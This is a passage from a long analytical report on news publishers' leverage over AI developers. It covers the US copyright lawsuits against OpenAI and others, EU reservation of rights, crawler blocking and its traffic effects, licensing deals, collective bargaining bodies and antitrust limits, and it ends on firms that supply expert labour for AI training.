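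In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, one of two chatbot rulings by San Francisco judges in June 2025, Judge William Alsup found that training on books was highly transformative and therefore fair, and that Anthropic could also buy printed books and scan them. But he held that fair use did not cover downloading pirated books to keep in a permanent library. Anthropic was facing a trial over those copies when it agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, roughly $3,000 a book. The settlement is a poor benchmark for training on unlicensed material, although *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) calls it one. Anthropic had already won on training and was paying for the way it got the books. The settlement also covers only past conduct, and it ended the case before any appeals court could review Alsup's reasoning.

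In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but warned that in many cases training without permission would be illegal. He thought the 13 authors suing Meta had made the wrong arguments and offered too little evidence of harm to their market. His decision binds only those authors. None of the three rulings binds the New York court hearing the news publishers' cases.

### Training on 10.8 million articles

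The publishers suing in New York are The New York Times, the owners of eight other newspapers including the Chicago Tribune, the magazine and website group Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. On 4 September 2026, they and the defendants, OpenAI and Microsoft, each asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the facts are not in serious dispute.

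The publishers' works total 10.8 million, PPC Land reports, citing OpenAI's brief. The Times accounts for 6,030,928 of them, published between 1928 and 2024. OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found only 6.3 million of the works in its training data, and that there is no evidence it copied the rest. The publishers look for copies by comparing texts. The Times and the newspaper group ask for judgment on an article only if 80 per cent of its three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two share a run of 16 words.

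OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that training serves a different purpose from newspapers, which write articles to engage readers, because training extracts patterns of language and facts about the world. The publishers replied in October that models that tell people the news serve the same purpose as newspapers. They also argue that OpenAI and Microsoft had no good reason to copy the articles, because the companies' own experts admit that the models did not need news to generalise (PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026)). This second argument may help the publishers in court, but it would hurt them in a negotiation, since a developer that can do without news has little reason to pay for it.

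The nature of the work probably favours OpenAI, because copyright protects news reports less strongly than novels. OpenAI picks examples that suit its case, such as sports results from 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics. A long investigation or a theatre review contains much more original expression than these.

The publishers point out that the companies copied whole articles. OpenAI answers that the court should ask how much of the text reaches the public. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 in which the chatbot reproduced one of the works at issue word for word. At that rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200. According to OpenAI, the publishers' experts found similar or lower rates. Those experts also used more than 250 million prompts to try to force the models to reproduce articles. OpenAI says they recovered parts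 of under 2.6 per cent of the works, and on average less than 4.4 per cent of the text of each. In the *Google Books* case, the plaintiffs' experts had extracted 16 per cent of a book, and the Second Circuit, the appeals court above Judge Stein's, still found fair use.

These figures are good evidence that ChatGPT rarely gives users copies of old articles. They don't settle whether people read newspapers less because ChatGPT tells them the facts in its own words. OpenAI's evidence on that question comes from the economist Avi Goldfarb, who studied individual users' data and found that adopting ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the publishers' sites. The publishers dispute his method, but OpenAI says they have produced no such analysis. Their evidence on traffic, much of which is blacked out in the public filings, includes Microsoft's records of people clicking through to the publishers'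 sites less often from its Copilot chatbot than from ordinary search results.

OpenAI also notes that the Times has more revenue and subscribers than ever. That is weaker evidence than Goldfarb's study, because the Times might have grown faster without ChatGPT.

In a filing on 1 September, the US Department of Justice sided with OpenAI. Besides making its points about competition and security, it argued that judges must assess each use of a work separately. In its view, training reveals nothing to the public and so can't replace an article, whatever a chatbot later writes. It accepted that a chatbot's use of a work may not be transformative if the chatbot reconstructs and distributes that work. The filing carries political weight, but Judge Stein doesn't have to follow it.

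How OpenAI got the articles may matter too, as it did for Anthropic. The publishers say OpenAI obtained the New York Times Annotated Corpus, a collection of more than 1.8 million articles whose licence allowed only non-commercial language research, education and technology development. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI denies fine-tuning GPT-3 on the corpus and says it filtered out the publishers' domains with a blocklist and did not bypass paywalls. If a court found that a developer had broken such a licence, a refusal written into a contract years earlier could still help the publisher.

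The publishers' leverage depends as much on damages as on liability. US law normally sets a minimum of $750 in damages for each infringed work if the owner registered it in time. The publishers want the court to count each article as a work, and OpenAI disputes this. If OpenAI had infringed all 6,030,928 of the Times's articles, the minimum would be about $4.5 billion. Counting each daily issue instead would give roughly 35,000 works and a minimum of about $26 million. The real figures would be lower, since OpenAI also contests the ownership and registration of millions of articles, but the gap would still be large enough to change how a company negotiates.

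Judge Stein has dismissed some of the publishers' lesser claims, most recently on 6 August, as OpenAI points out on its website. He had not decided the September motions when Rijo reported on them on 2 November.

### Fetching today's news

Retrieval involves different copying, so the court has to apply the four factors again. When a user asked ChatGPT about a recent event, its browsing tool sent a query to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which returned links and short extracts. ChatGPT then requested the text of some of those pages and wrote an answer with links. For now, the publishers want a ruling on this copying only against Microsoft, because a dispute over sanctions has delayed that part of their case against OpenAI. OpenAI has asked for a ruling in its favour.

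OpenAI describes browsing as a research tool that collects facts from many pages, and says it limits how many words an answer can take from one source. It also says that over 96 per cent of the copies the publishers complain about were only extracts in Bing's results. On market effect, it relies on *Google Books*, in which the Second Circuit accepted that a short extract might cost an author a sale by giving the reader a fact. The court did not count this as market harm, because copyright does not protect facts.

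The publishers' argument about purpose is stronger here than it is for training. A reader who asks a chatbot what happened in this morning's vote wants the same information the newspaper's article provides, and a good answer may end the reader's search. The Third Circuit's objection that Ross competed directly by using the material for a similar purpose fits this situation better than pretraining. Wikimedia's brief makes much the same distinction.

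The publishers also cite Cloudflare figures showing that in June 2025 OpenAI's crawlers fetched 1,500 pages for every visitor OpenAI sent to a website, compared with 18 for Google. But crawlers that collect training data don't send visitors to websites, so the ratio is a poor measure of how many readers a newspaper lost to ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI argues that even if browsing is not fair use, publishers who knew how to refuse and didn't gave it an implied licence. It announced its browsing program in March 2023 and explained how websites could block it with robots.txt. Times employees discussed the announcement on 1 April, but the newspaper took nearly a year to block the program. The publishers reply that copyright does not work on an opt-out basis, and that they had objected through their terms of use, blocks and lawsuits.

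If Judge Stein accepted OpenAI's argument, publishers that had not blocked OpenAI would be treated as having consented, and blocking it would end the licence. Publishers would lose their claims for the months before they blocked it. They would have a clear way to refuse from then on, unless he decided that browsing was fair use anyway.

Judge Stein ruled in December 2025 that OpenAI did not break a digital lock by ignoring Ziff Davis's robots.txt file, which gives instructions to crawlers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). Ziff Davis had brought the claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans people from getting around technology that controls access to copyrighted works. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* notes that no court had ruled on this in an AI copyright case before. A publisher that uses a paywall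 or password probably has a better claim, because these are more like locks. Canadian news publishers brought a claim of this kind against Anthropic in October 2026, Mills reports.

### Market dilution

A model might damage the market for articles without ever reproducing one. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria suggested that AI could flood a market with so many competing works that human authors would sell less and have less reason to write, an effect lawyers call market dilution. He thought it might affect news more than some other kinds of writing, and the publishers have based part of their case on his remarks.

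They calculate that at OpenAI's published prices, generating a million news-style articles of 500 words each would cost about $6,800, or less than a cent per article. They say Prism News runs 200 AI-generated publications with four employees. A local newspaper that pays reporters can't match those costs, and advertisers may buy space on the cheaper sites.

The main objection is that copyright has never protected writers against competition as such. Anyone may write another crime novel or another report of the same election. The Department of Justice argues that a new work legally harms the market for an earlier one only if the two are substantially similar. It gives the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. If learning from a work and then competing with it were infringement, everything she published would have infringed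 his copyright. Judge Alsup had made a similar comparison in *Bartz*, to children learning to write at school.

Chhabria answered that this comparison ignores scale, since one person with a chatbot can produce thousands of articles in a day, far more than Didion could. The Copyright Act also refers to the effect on a work's "potential market" or "value", without limiting this to effects caused by copies. The US Copyright Office endorsed a similar theory in a 2025 report, though the Department of Justice says the report's reasoning deserves no deference.

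Causation is a harder problem for the publishers. They need to show that copying their articles caused the flood of cheap news, and the training experiments suggest that a model trained without any one newspaper's articles would write such news about as well. But judges may also ask what would happen if everyone copied in the same way. The publishers could then argue from the effect of removing all news text from training, which could be larger than the effect of removing a single archive. No court has yet decided a case on market dilution, and Chhabria's comments on it were not necessary to his ruling, since Meta won.

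### Licences as evidence of harm

The publishers argue that they lose licence fees as well as readers when OpenAI trains on their work for free. Other developers pay for news, so the publishers say OpenAI is avoiding a price that the market has already set. But developers' willingness to pay depends partly on whether they think the law requires it. The publishers are entitled to fees only if training isn't fair use, so a judge who counts the unpaid fees as harm is assuming that training needs a licence, which is what the judge is supposed to be deciding.

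Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees for broadly this reason. Chhabria thought that otherwise the copyright owner would win on market effect every time. In the Ross case, Judge Bibas took the opposite view and found that the effect on a potential market for AI training data was enough (Ballard Spahr, 2025). Mills reads the Third Circuit as holding that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That reading is much broader than Montgomery-Reeves's own summary of the decision, which rests on Ross competing with Westlaw and having a similar purpose.

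Refusing to count the fees is also somewhat circular, because it assumes that the publishers have no right to charge them. The Second Circuit has partly avoided this problem by looking at the kind of use. In 1994 it counted lost fees against the oil company Texaco, whose researchers had photocopied journal articles, because publishers already had a workable system for selling photocopying licences. In 2006 it did not count them against a publisher that reproduced concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead, because that use was transformative. Judge Stein may therefore have to decide how transformative AI training is before he can decide whether lost licence fees count.

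Existing deals are ambiguous evidence of a market for training rights, since some of them only buy access or avoid litigation, as Sag argued. A developer that saw a 30 per cent chance of losing $200 million in a lawsuit could reasonably pay up to $60 million for a licence that ended the suit, even if the articles added nothing to its model. After a final ruling in its favour, it would pay nothing for them. The most persuasive evidence of a real training market would be a developer paying only for the right to train on text it already had, when it had little reason to fear a lawsuit.

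### Reserving rights in Europe

In the European Union, right holders can refuse in advance. A 2019 directive lets anyone, including a company, copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, which means analysing large amounts of material by computer. The exception does not apply if the right holder has reserved the work, and for material on the web the reservation must be machine-readable. Research organisations mining for scientific purposes can ignore the reservation.

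A European newspaper that has validly reserved its rights doesn't have to prove that a developer damaged its market or copied for the wrong purpose, so its position is simpler than that of the Times. But it has to reserve those rights before the copying happens, because a developer that lawfully copied its articles earlier may have no duty to pay for them.

Courts are still working out what counts as a reservation. A German photographer sued LAION, a non-profit that compiled a large dataset for training image generators, for copying his picture from a site whose terms banned automated copying. Hamburg's higher regional court rejected his appeal in December 2025. It found that a ban written in ordinary language was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION made its copy. Software is now much better at understanding a website's terms, so a court might treat the same words differently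 if a developer copied the picture today.

A Munich court went further against OpenAI in November 2025, in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that a model which has memorised a text contains a copy of it, and that the mining exception doesn't cover this copying because it goes beyond analysis. On this reasoning, a right holder could object to memorisation without having reserved any rights. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal. A week earlier, by contrast, the High Court in London had held that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was not an infringing copy because the model did not store the pictures it had learned from.

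The Munich approach could also help publishers when a model was trained abroad. Copyright laws apply country by country, and American developers can say they trained their models in the United States. This may be an obstacle in the Danish publishers' suit against OpenAI. But if a model contains copies of their articles, the publishers can argue that OpenAI is using those copies wherever it offers ChatGPT. In 2025, in the publisher Like Company's case against Google, a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether training a chatbot counts as reproduction and whether the mining exception covers it. The answer will guide courts in every member state, including Denmark.

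### What each outcome would do to a refusal

In the United States, the possible results would affect old and new articles differently:

| Outcome in the New York cases | Articles OpenAI has already copied | Articles published from now on |
|---|---|---|
| Training and retrieval are both fair use | No payment | Publishers can refuse only through paywalls, blocks and contracts |
| Training is fair use but retrieval is not | No payment for training, and damages for some fetched pages | Publishers can legally refuse use in answers, but not training |
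| Neither is fair use | Damages or a settlement | Publishers can legally refuse both |
| Training is fair use only with lawfully acquired copies | Payment where OpenAI broke a licence or used pirated copies | A developer may be able to train on any copy it lawfully buys |
| The parties settle | Payment on private terms | Depends on the settlement, and other publishers get no precedent |

Even a complete victory would come too late for the publishers to withhold their archives from existing models. They could ask the judge to order OpenAI to delete or retrain those models, but American judges can refuse such an order and award money instead. The Department of Justice has already argued that a few unusual outputs could not justify shutting down training. If the judge awarded only money, OpenAI would in effect have bought the articles against the publishers' wishes, at a price set by the court.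 But OpenAI would have to copy the archive again to train its next model. A publisher that had won could refuse permission, and its old articles would regain some value.

If OpenAI wins its argument that training is fair use, publishers could still withhold articles that aren't free to read, because fair use gives a developer no right to demand access to them. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), such a ruling would be a massive blow to the industry, and it would certainly hurt writers and small publishers whose work is already free to read. But a newspaper with a strict paywall could still refuse to give a developer an account, and it could sue for breach of contract if someone used a subscriber's account to crawl its articles. Reddit is relying partly on claims of this kind.

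A ruling that training is fair use but retrieval is not would probably suit large newspapers better than it sounds. They would lose their claim for past training, but the experiments suggest that a single newspaper adds little to a model's training. They would have a legal right to refuse retrieval of today's reporting, which a developer can't get from an old copy of the web. Novelists would gain almost nothing from the ruling, since few people need a chatbot to retrieve a novel.

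The losing side will probably appeal, and the case could take years to finish. Until then, publishers can threaten developers with a loss that neither side can estimate well. That uncertainty gives publishers some leverage, even over articles that a final ruling might let developers use for free.

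## Whether publishers can block crawlers and bargain together

While the courts decide whether developers need permission, publishers can try to keep AI crawlers out by technical means and negotiate together. So far they have found it much easier to put up blocks than to hold out as a group.

### How a site turns a crawler away

A robots.txt file works only if a crawler's operator chooses to obey it. The technical standard, "Robots Exclusion Protocol", warns that its rules "are not a form of access authorization". The site owner also has to know each crawler's name, which the operator chooses.

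A network-level block refuses a crawler's requests. Companies such as Cloudflare and Akamai, which handle traffic between websites and their visitors, can recognise a crawler by its network address or behaviour and block it. Since July 2025 Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. Crawlers can respond by changing addresses. Tests that ask visitors to prove they are human are less effective now that AI can solve them.

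A site can also ask crawlers to pay. Under Cloudflare's "pay per crawl" system, a crawler that requests a page gets back a price and the standard web code 402, "payment required". The crawler can agree to pay or leave without the page. A Cloudflare executive said in RSL Collective's *RSL AI Licensing 1.0 Now an Official Industry Standard* (2025) that its customers sent over a billion of these requests for payment a day. The number of crawlers that paid may be tiny.

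Developers can store an article and use it many times, so a price per crawl may be far too low. Suppose a developer pays one cent to copy an article and uses it in 10,000 answers. If 5 per cent of those answers each replace a visit to the newspaper's page, and each visit would have earned two cents from advertising, the newspaper gets one cent and loses $10. David Buttle, a consultant to publishers, therefore wants developers to pay for each use, according to *AI licensing coalition SPUR in huge expansion* (Tobitt, 2026).

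Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a standard for licence terms that software can read. A site can use it to state a price, for example, or to ask for a contribution in kind. Version 1.0, from December 2025, also lets a site accept ordinary search engines but refuse AI search. In Europe these terms might count as a machine-readable reservation of rights. Elsewhere a crawler can ignore them as easily as robots.txt, unless a network company enforces them.

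### Whether crawlers comply

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) studied 130 self-declared bots over 40 days on 36 websites run by the researchers' university. On one busy site, the researchers tried three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. The bots obeyed stricter rules less, which is a problem for publishers who want to close off their pages entirely. AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. AI assistants and crawlers that collect training data obeyed the rules more than ordinary search engines' crawlers did, but less than the bots that marketers use to study search rankings.

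These results come from one university, and some of the worst behaviour may come from impostors, since any bot can use another's name. Kim and colleagues also cite a smaller study of seven AI bots that visited a site. Six obeyed robots.txt, as their developers had promised. The seventh, from the Chinese company ByteDance, which had made no such promise, ignored the file. The best-known developers' main crawlers are therefore probably fairly reliable, while search bots and bots that hide their identity are a bigger problem. In September 2026, about 300 publishers urged the US Congress to ban "stealth" bots (Stanciuc 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*).

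Some publishers now block archives as well as AI developers. By mid-2026 more than 340 local news sites in the United States were limiting the Internet Archive's access to their stories, according to Techdirt. Publishers feared that AI companies would take their articles from the archive.

### What blocking costs in readers

Zhao and Berman (2025), in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, tried to measure how many visitors a newspaper loses by blocking AI crawlers. They followed 30 large newspaper sites, about three-quarters of which blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. Because the sites began blocking at different times, Zhao and Berman could compare those that had already blocked with those that had not.

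The first version of the study, from December 2025, reported that blocking reduced total traffic by 23 per cent and visits by people by 14 per cent. A revised version from April 2026 reported a smaller fall of about 7 per cent within six weeks, with similar results from three sources of traffic data. One of these, a household panel that excludes bots, showed a fall of 6.5 per cent, with a range from a fall of 15 per cent to a rise of 2 per cent. After about 20 weeks the loss was no longer distinguishable from zero. The study also found no loss among sites ranked 101st to 500th by traffic.

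Zhao and Berman think that chatbots may mention newspapers that block crawlers less often, so fewer people think of visiting them. That seems unlikely to explain a 7 per cent fall in a newspaper's visits within weeks in 2023, when few people got their news from chatbots. Blocking training crawlers also couldn't remove a newspaper from models that already existed. But the researchers found no sign that the newspapers were losing readers before they blocked crawlers. Blocking most likely reduced visits to large newspapers slightly for a while and had no measurable effect on small ones. The figures cover blocks made before May 2024, and the effect may have changed as more people use AI search.

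### Why Google is harder to refuse

Google's main crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for both ordinary search results and AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown in search. Since 2023 publishers have been able to stop Google from training its Gemini models on their pages without leaving search, but that setting doesn't cover AI Overviews. A site can ask Google not to show extracts, which keeps its text out of the summaries but also removes the description from its ordinary search listing.

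Stanciuc reports that Google's search referrals to more than 2,500 news sites fell by a third in the year to November 2025. At that rate, a newspaper that used to get 300,000 visits a month from Google now gets 200,000. If it blocked Googlebot, it would lose those too and probably not recover the other 100,000, because Google could summarise its competitors' articles instead. Google's answers would get noticeably worse only if all the newspapers in a country blocked it together.

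European regulators have objected to this arrangement. In March 2024 the French competition authority fined Google €250 million for breaking commitments to publishers. It found, among other things, that Google had used publishers' content for its chatbot and at first gave them no way to object without affecting their search listings. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether publishers could refuse Google's AI uses without losing their place in search. In January 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority proposed requiring Google to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews. Such a rule would help publishers more than any new blocking tool, because they could refuse without giving up search traffic.

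### Selling alone

Most publishers known to have won large payments from AI developers negotiated alone. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products. The Journal later reported that Amazon would pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, or about 1 per cent of the newspaper's revenue. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that News Corp has also licensed its content to Meta for up to $50 million a year.

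| Agreement | Reported value | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | About $50 million a year, partly in credits | Show articles in answers and use them to improve its products, which may include training |
| The New York Times and Amazon, 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | Show summaries and short excerpts, and train its models |
| News Corp and Meta | Up to $50 million a year | Use the content in its AI products |
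| More than 20 publishers and Apple, November 2026 | Undisclosed; each is paid by use from a set pool | Use past and current reporting in Siri AI answers |

The market seems to be moving from training to retrieval. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that training is becoming less common in the deals tracked by the analyst Rob Kelly. One reason is that a single newspaper makes little difference to a model's general ability, as the training experiments found. Developers may also expect to win the right to train for free.

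Apple's agreements fit this pattern. Apple announced on 30 November 2026 that it would include "past and real-time reporting" in answers from Siri AI, its voice assistant. The aim is to make the answers more timely and accurate, according to *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers* (Scire, 2026). The agreements cover more than 20 news organisations, according to Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*. Siri AI uses models based on Google's Gemini, so Apple may need training rights less than a company that builds its own chatbot.

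The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool* cites two people familiar with the deals as saying that Apple has set aside a pool of money and will divide it according to how much it uses each publisher's work. If the pool stays the same size, each new publisher reduces the others' shares. For example, a $20 million pool would pay 20 equally used publishers $1 million each, and 40 of them $500,000 each. Publishers would then be competing for Apple's money even after signing.

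Early in 2026, some publishers reported "meaningful" revenue from AI licensing deals they had signed with Meta the previous December, according to Digiday's *Publishers cautiously count AI licensing as notable revenue amid programmatic strain* (2026). Condé Nast, which publishes Vogue and The New Yorker, has also signed a multi-year deal with Meta (Davies (2026), *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*).

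Most publishers have no such deal. A former Google executive told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, that OpenAI appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest, and that Google signs a handful more. OpenAI has signed about 20 publishers and faces a similar number of lawsuits, as Tobitt (2026) reports in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*. It did sign India's two largest newspaper groups, but for much less than it reportedly pays News Corp. It pays an estimated $5 million a year to the publisher of The Times of India and $3 million to the Indian Express group.

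Smaller publishers earn royalties mostly from AI tools that companies run for their own staff, not from ChatGPT, according to Digiday's *AI royalties for small and midsize publishers*. Trade associations have also negotiated template contracts that small publishers can sign individually. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) warns that the prices and deal structures companies agree on now will be hard to change later. If so, publishers without a deal have had no say in the terms that developers may eventually offer them.

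### Three ways of acting together

Publishers' joint efforts differ mainly in how far they bind their members.

| Body | What it does | What members may still do alone | Payment from AI developers so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPUR | Sets shared standards | Negotiate and sign any deal | None through SPUR, which doesn't sell licences |
| RSL Collective, now the Internet Licensing Collective | Sells one licence for all its members' work | Sign their own deals, or leave a particular licence | Yahoo, amount undisclosed |
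| Danish Press Publications' Collective Management Organisation (DPCMO) | Bargains for nearly the whole national press | Little in practice, since members have kept to joint bargaining | A deal with the small company ProRata, but none with OpenAI |

SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights) is the loosest of the three. The BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, the Telegraph and Sky News launched it in February 2026, and by October it had over 80 members in more than 20 countries, including The New York Times. Its first standard, published that month, gives developers a way to record when they retrieve, use, cite or display an article and report this to the publisher. A newspaper that knows how often a chatbot uses its work can ask for a better price, but this depends on developers agreeing to send the reports.

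The RSL Collective goes further by offering a blanket licence, which covers every member's work for a single fee. Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard* reports that the Collective sees itself as the equivalent of ASCAP and BMI, the US bodies that collect royalties for songwriters. Membership is free and, according to Digiday's *Arena Group, BuzzFeed, USA Today Co, Vox Media join RSL's AI content*, non-exclusive, so members can still sell to OpenAI directly.

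Yahoo joined this scheme in November 2026, as the collective was changing its name. The Internet Licensing Collective claims more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms (Schwartz (2026), in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage*). Yahoo will pay for content used in the answers of Scout, its AI search tool. According to Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model*, the fee is a percentage of revenue that rises as revenue grows, so that new companies can afford to join. The collective divides the money according to how much Scout uses each publisher's work and whether it credits the publisher. An article that only confirms a fact might earn less than election results that Scout displays with the source's name (Deck (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of "Spotify-like" collective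 AI content licensing model*).

Yahoo is an easy first customer because it is itself a publisher and was among the standard's first supporters, according to RSL Collective's *New RSL Web Standard and Collective Rights Organization Automate Content Licensing* (2025). Its decision shows that the system can work, but is little evidence of whether OpenAI or Google would pay. Guaglione also cites an estimate by Mather Economics, a publishing analytics firm, that collective licensing could bring publishers 15 to 35 per cent of AI companies' revenue. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, that would be at least $7.5 billion, or 150 times what News Corp reportedly gets from OpenAI. No developer has agreed to pay close to that much.

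The Danish body is the most binding. Its chief executive, Karen Rønde, wrote for Project Syndicate in early 2025 that it dates from 2021 and represents 99 per cent of the country's news industry. The culture ministry has authorised it to grant extended collective licences, which also cover publishers that haven't joined unless they object. It has interim agreements with Google, Bing and other search engines for the extracts in their results, although it and Google still disagree about the price.

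It has had far less success with AI developers. In 2024 it threatened to sue OpenAI unless the company made a group deal, and OpenAI's lawyer replied that further communication would not be productive. Rønde told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI and Google, which makes Gemini, did not dispute having trained on Danish articles but would not pay for them. The group then tried mediation, which companies can decline, and announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026. No Danish news organisation had a deal with OpenAI at the time. Rønde would like compulsory arbitration in which the arbitrator must choose one side's final offer. This gives both sides a reason to make a moderate offer.

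Apple's response shows that a united refusal can backfire. Apple would not agree terms with the Danish group for its Apple News app, so the group and its allies reported the company to the police for copyright infringement. Apple then withdrew the app from Denmark. This ended the unpaid use, but the publishers got no money and lost whatever readers the app had brought them.

Denmark has since approved an extended collective licence specifically for AI, though for a different body. Foged (2026) explains in *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining* that Tekst & Node, which licenses literary works, can now offer licences for AI tools that schools and companies use internally. Authors can opt out at two points, first by reserving their rights under EU copyright law and then by opting out of the licence. If they don't reserve their rights, developers can mine their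 work for free. If they do but don't opt out of the licence, they get a share of the licence fees on fixed terms. An author who forgets the second step therefore loses much less than one who forgets the first.

### Le Monde's doubts

Louis Dreyfus, chief executive of the French newspaper Le Monde, said in June 2026 that he was not convinced by SPUR. Le Monde already had deals with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta and expected to sign more that year, so he didn't see what membership would add. He also didn't want to pay fees to sit "on the passenger seat", and thought groups could be less agile and less powerful because nobody feels fully responsible.

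Douglas McCabe of the Guardian replied that SPUR's founders could get deals too, and had created it because they cared about the future of journalism. He said members needed to agree only on simple principles. McCabe also rejected collective licensing, which he said would "minimise the outcome", yet the Reuters Institute lists the Guardian as a member of the RSL Collective, which exists to sell collective licences. Buttle argued that joint action would strengthen publishers' strategic position. He has also pointed out that publishers are fragmented, while the buyers are a handful of very rich companies that can shape the market.

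These replies explain why the industry needs SPUR better than they explain why Le Monde does. If OpenAI usually signs one newspaper per country, Le Monde's position may be valuable partly because other French newspapers don't share it. Le Monde's strongest reason to join is probably that its contracts will expire, and reliable records of how often chatbots use its articles would help it negotiate new ones. But it would get much of that benefit from a common standard without paying for membership.

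### What competition law allows

In the United States, competitors usually break the law if they agree on a price or agree to refuse a customer until it pays more. In 1983 about 100 Washington lawyers who defended poor people at public expense stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The city soon gave in, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the boycott was illegal. Newspapers that agreed to block OpenAI until it paid them all would run a similar risk. Each newspaper can lawfully decide on its own to block OpenAI, even if the others do the same.

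Publishers run less legal risk if they sell licences together than if they refuse together to sell them. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that blanket music licences were not automatically illegal, since they saved enormous effort and songwriters could still sell their songs individually. That is probably one reason the RSL Collective is non-exclusive. But court orders require ASCAP and BMI to license anyone who applies, and a judge sets the fee if the two sides can't agree. A publishers' body under similar orders could collect money efficiently, but it couldn't refuse to license an AI developer.

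SPUR avoids most of this risk by leaving prices and deals to its members. The template contracts for small publishers are similar, because each publisher signs for itself. Congress has considered bills that would let news publishers negotiate jointly with the largest platforms, but none had become law when publishers first needed one to bargain over chatbots. The safe harbour that advocates of collective bargaining want would have to cover joint refusals to sell as well as joint sales, since a group that can't refuse has little bargaining power.

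European competition law also forbids price agreements between rivals, but it gives officially approved bodies such as the Danish one more leeway. EU rules on collective rights management require these bodies to negotiate in good faith and license on objective terms, so they can hold out for a fair price more easily than they can refuse a developer altogether.

### Whether publishers behave as the example predicts

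In the ten-publisher example, each publisher does better by selling, no matter what the others do, and most large publishers with an offer have sold. The New York Times is suing OpenAI and selling to Amazon. USA Today Co. has also sued OpenAI and earns money from other AI licences. Publishers in a coalition keep their own deals, and neither SPUR nor the RSL Collective asks them to stop.

Publishers that block AI crawlers are not necessarily acting together, even when many do it. When the Times blocked OpenAI's crawler in August 2023, Data Leverage's *A Harbinger of the Future of Content?* (2023) called it the start of a data strike, but warned that a strike needs collective action and that a rival newspaper might overtake the Times by embracing AI. The Times has since sold training rights to Amazon, so its block on OpenAI now looks more like a way to choose its customers. Most newspapers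 that block crawlers have probably had no offer to turn down, and they lose little by refusing.

Publishers without a deal have done worse than the last publisher to sign in the example's main case, which still gets $50,000. Their position resembles the case in which archives are perfect substitutes and a publisher that bargains alone gets nothing. If one French newspaper is enough for OpenAI, it has little reason to pay for a second. The cost of negotiating and managing each contract also makes small deals unattractive.

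The example leaves out competition between developers. News Corp sold licences to OpenAI and then to Meta, because licensing articles to one developer doesn't use them up. A developer whose rivals can quote today's Wall Street Journal may pay more to do the same. Some large publishers may therefore get better prices by selling to competing developers than by holding out, but this doesn't help a publisher that no developer needs.

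Denmark is the strongest evidence that joint bargaining is not enough. Nearly every publisher there has kept to it, which the example suggests is the difficult part, yet OpenAI has not paid. The example assumes that the developer loses the data when talks fail, but OpenAI allegedly trained on Danish articles at least until the summer of 2024. It can also wait for the courts, and Denmark is a small market. New reporting gives the publishers more to withhold, if their blocks work and chatbots can't find the same facts elsewhere.

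## Whether withholding changes the pace or the terms of automation

Denmark's publishers have stuck together, but there are relatively few of them. Medicine and law have far more members, and a developer that can't use their published work can hire some of them to write, grade and demonstrate tasks instead. How soon AI takes over a profession's work depends partly on how easily developers can hire its members this way. Even if the profession can't delay the technology, its members may win better terms.

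### Hiring members one at a time

The firms that supply experts to AI developers have grown very quickly. Mercor began in 2023 as a maker of recruitment software. *The AI "data factory" behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (Qiezi, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, puts its revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91 per cent came from companies that build general-purpose models. Mercor pays around two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, or roughly $410 million in those six months. Its rivals include Scale AI, Handshake AI and Surge AI, which specialises in experts' judgments of which answer is better.

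In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company has more than five million experts in its network, though he doesn't say how many are working at any one time.

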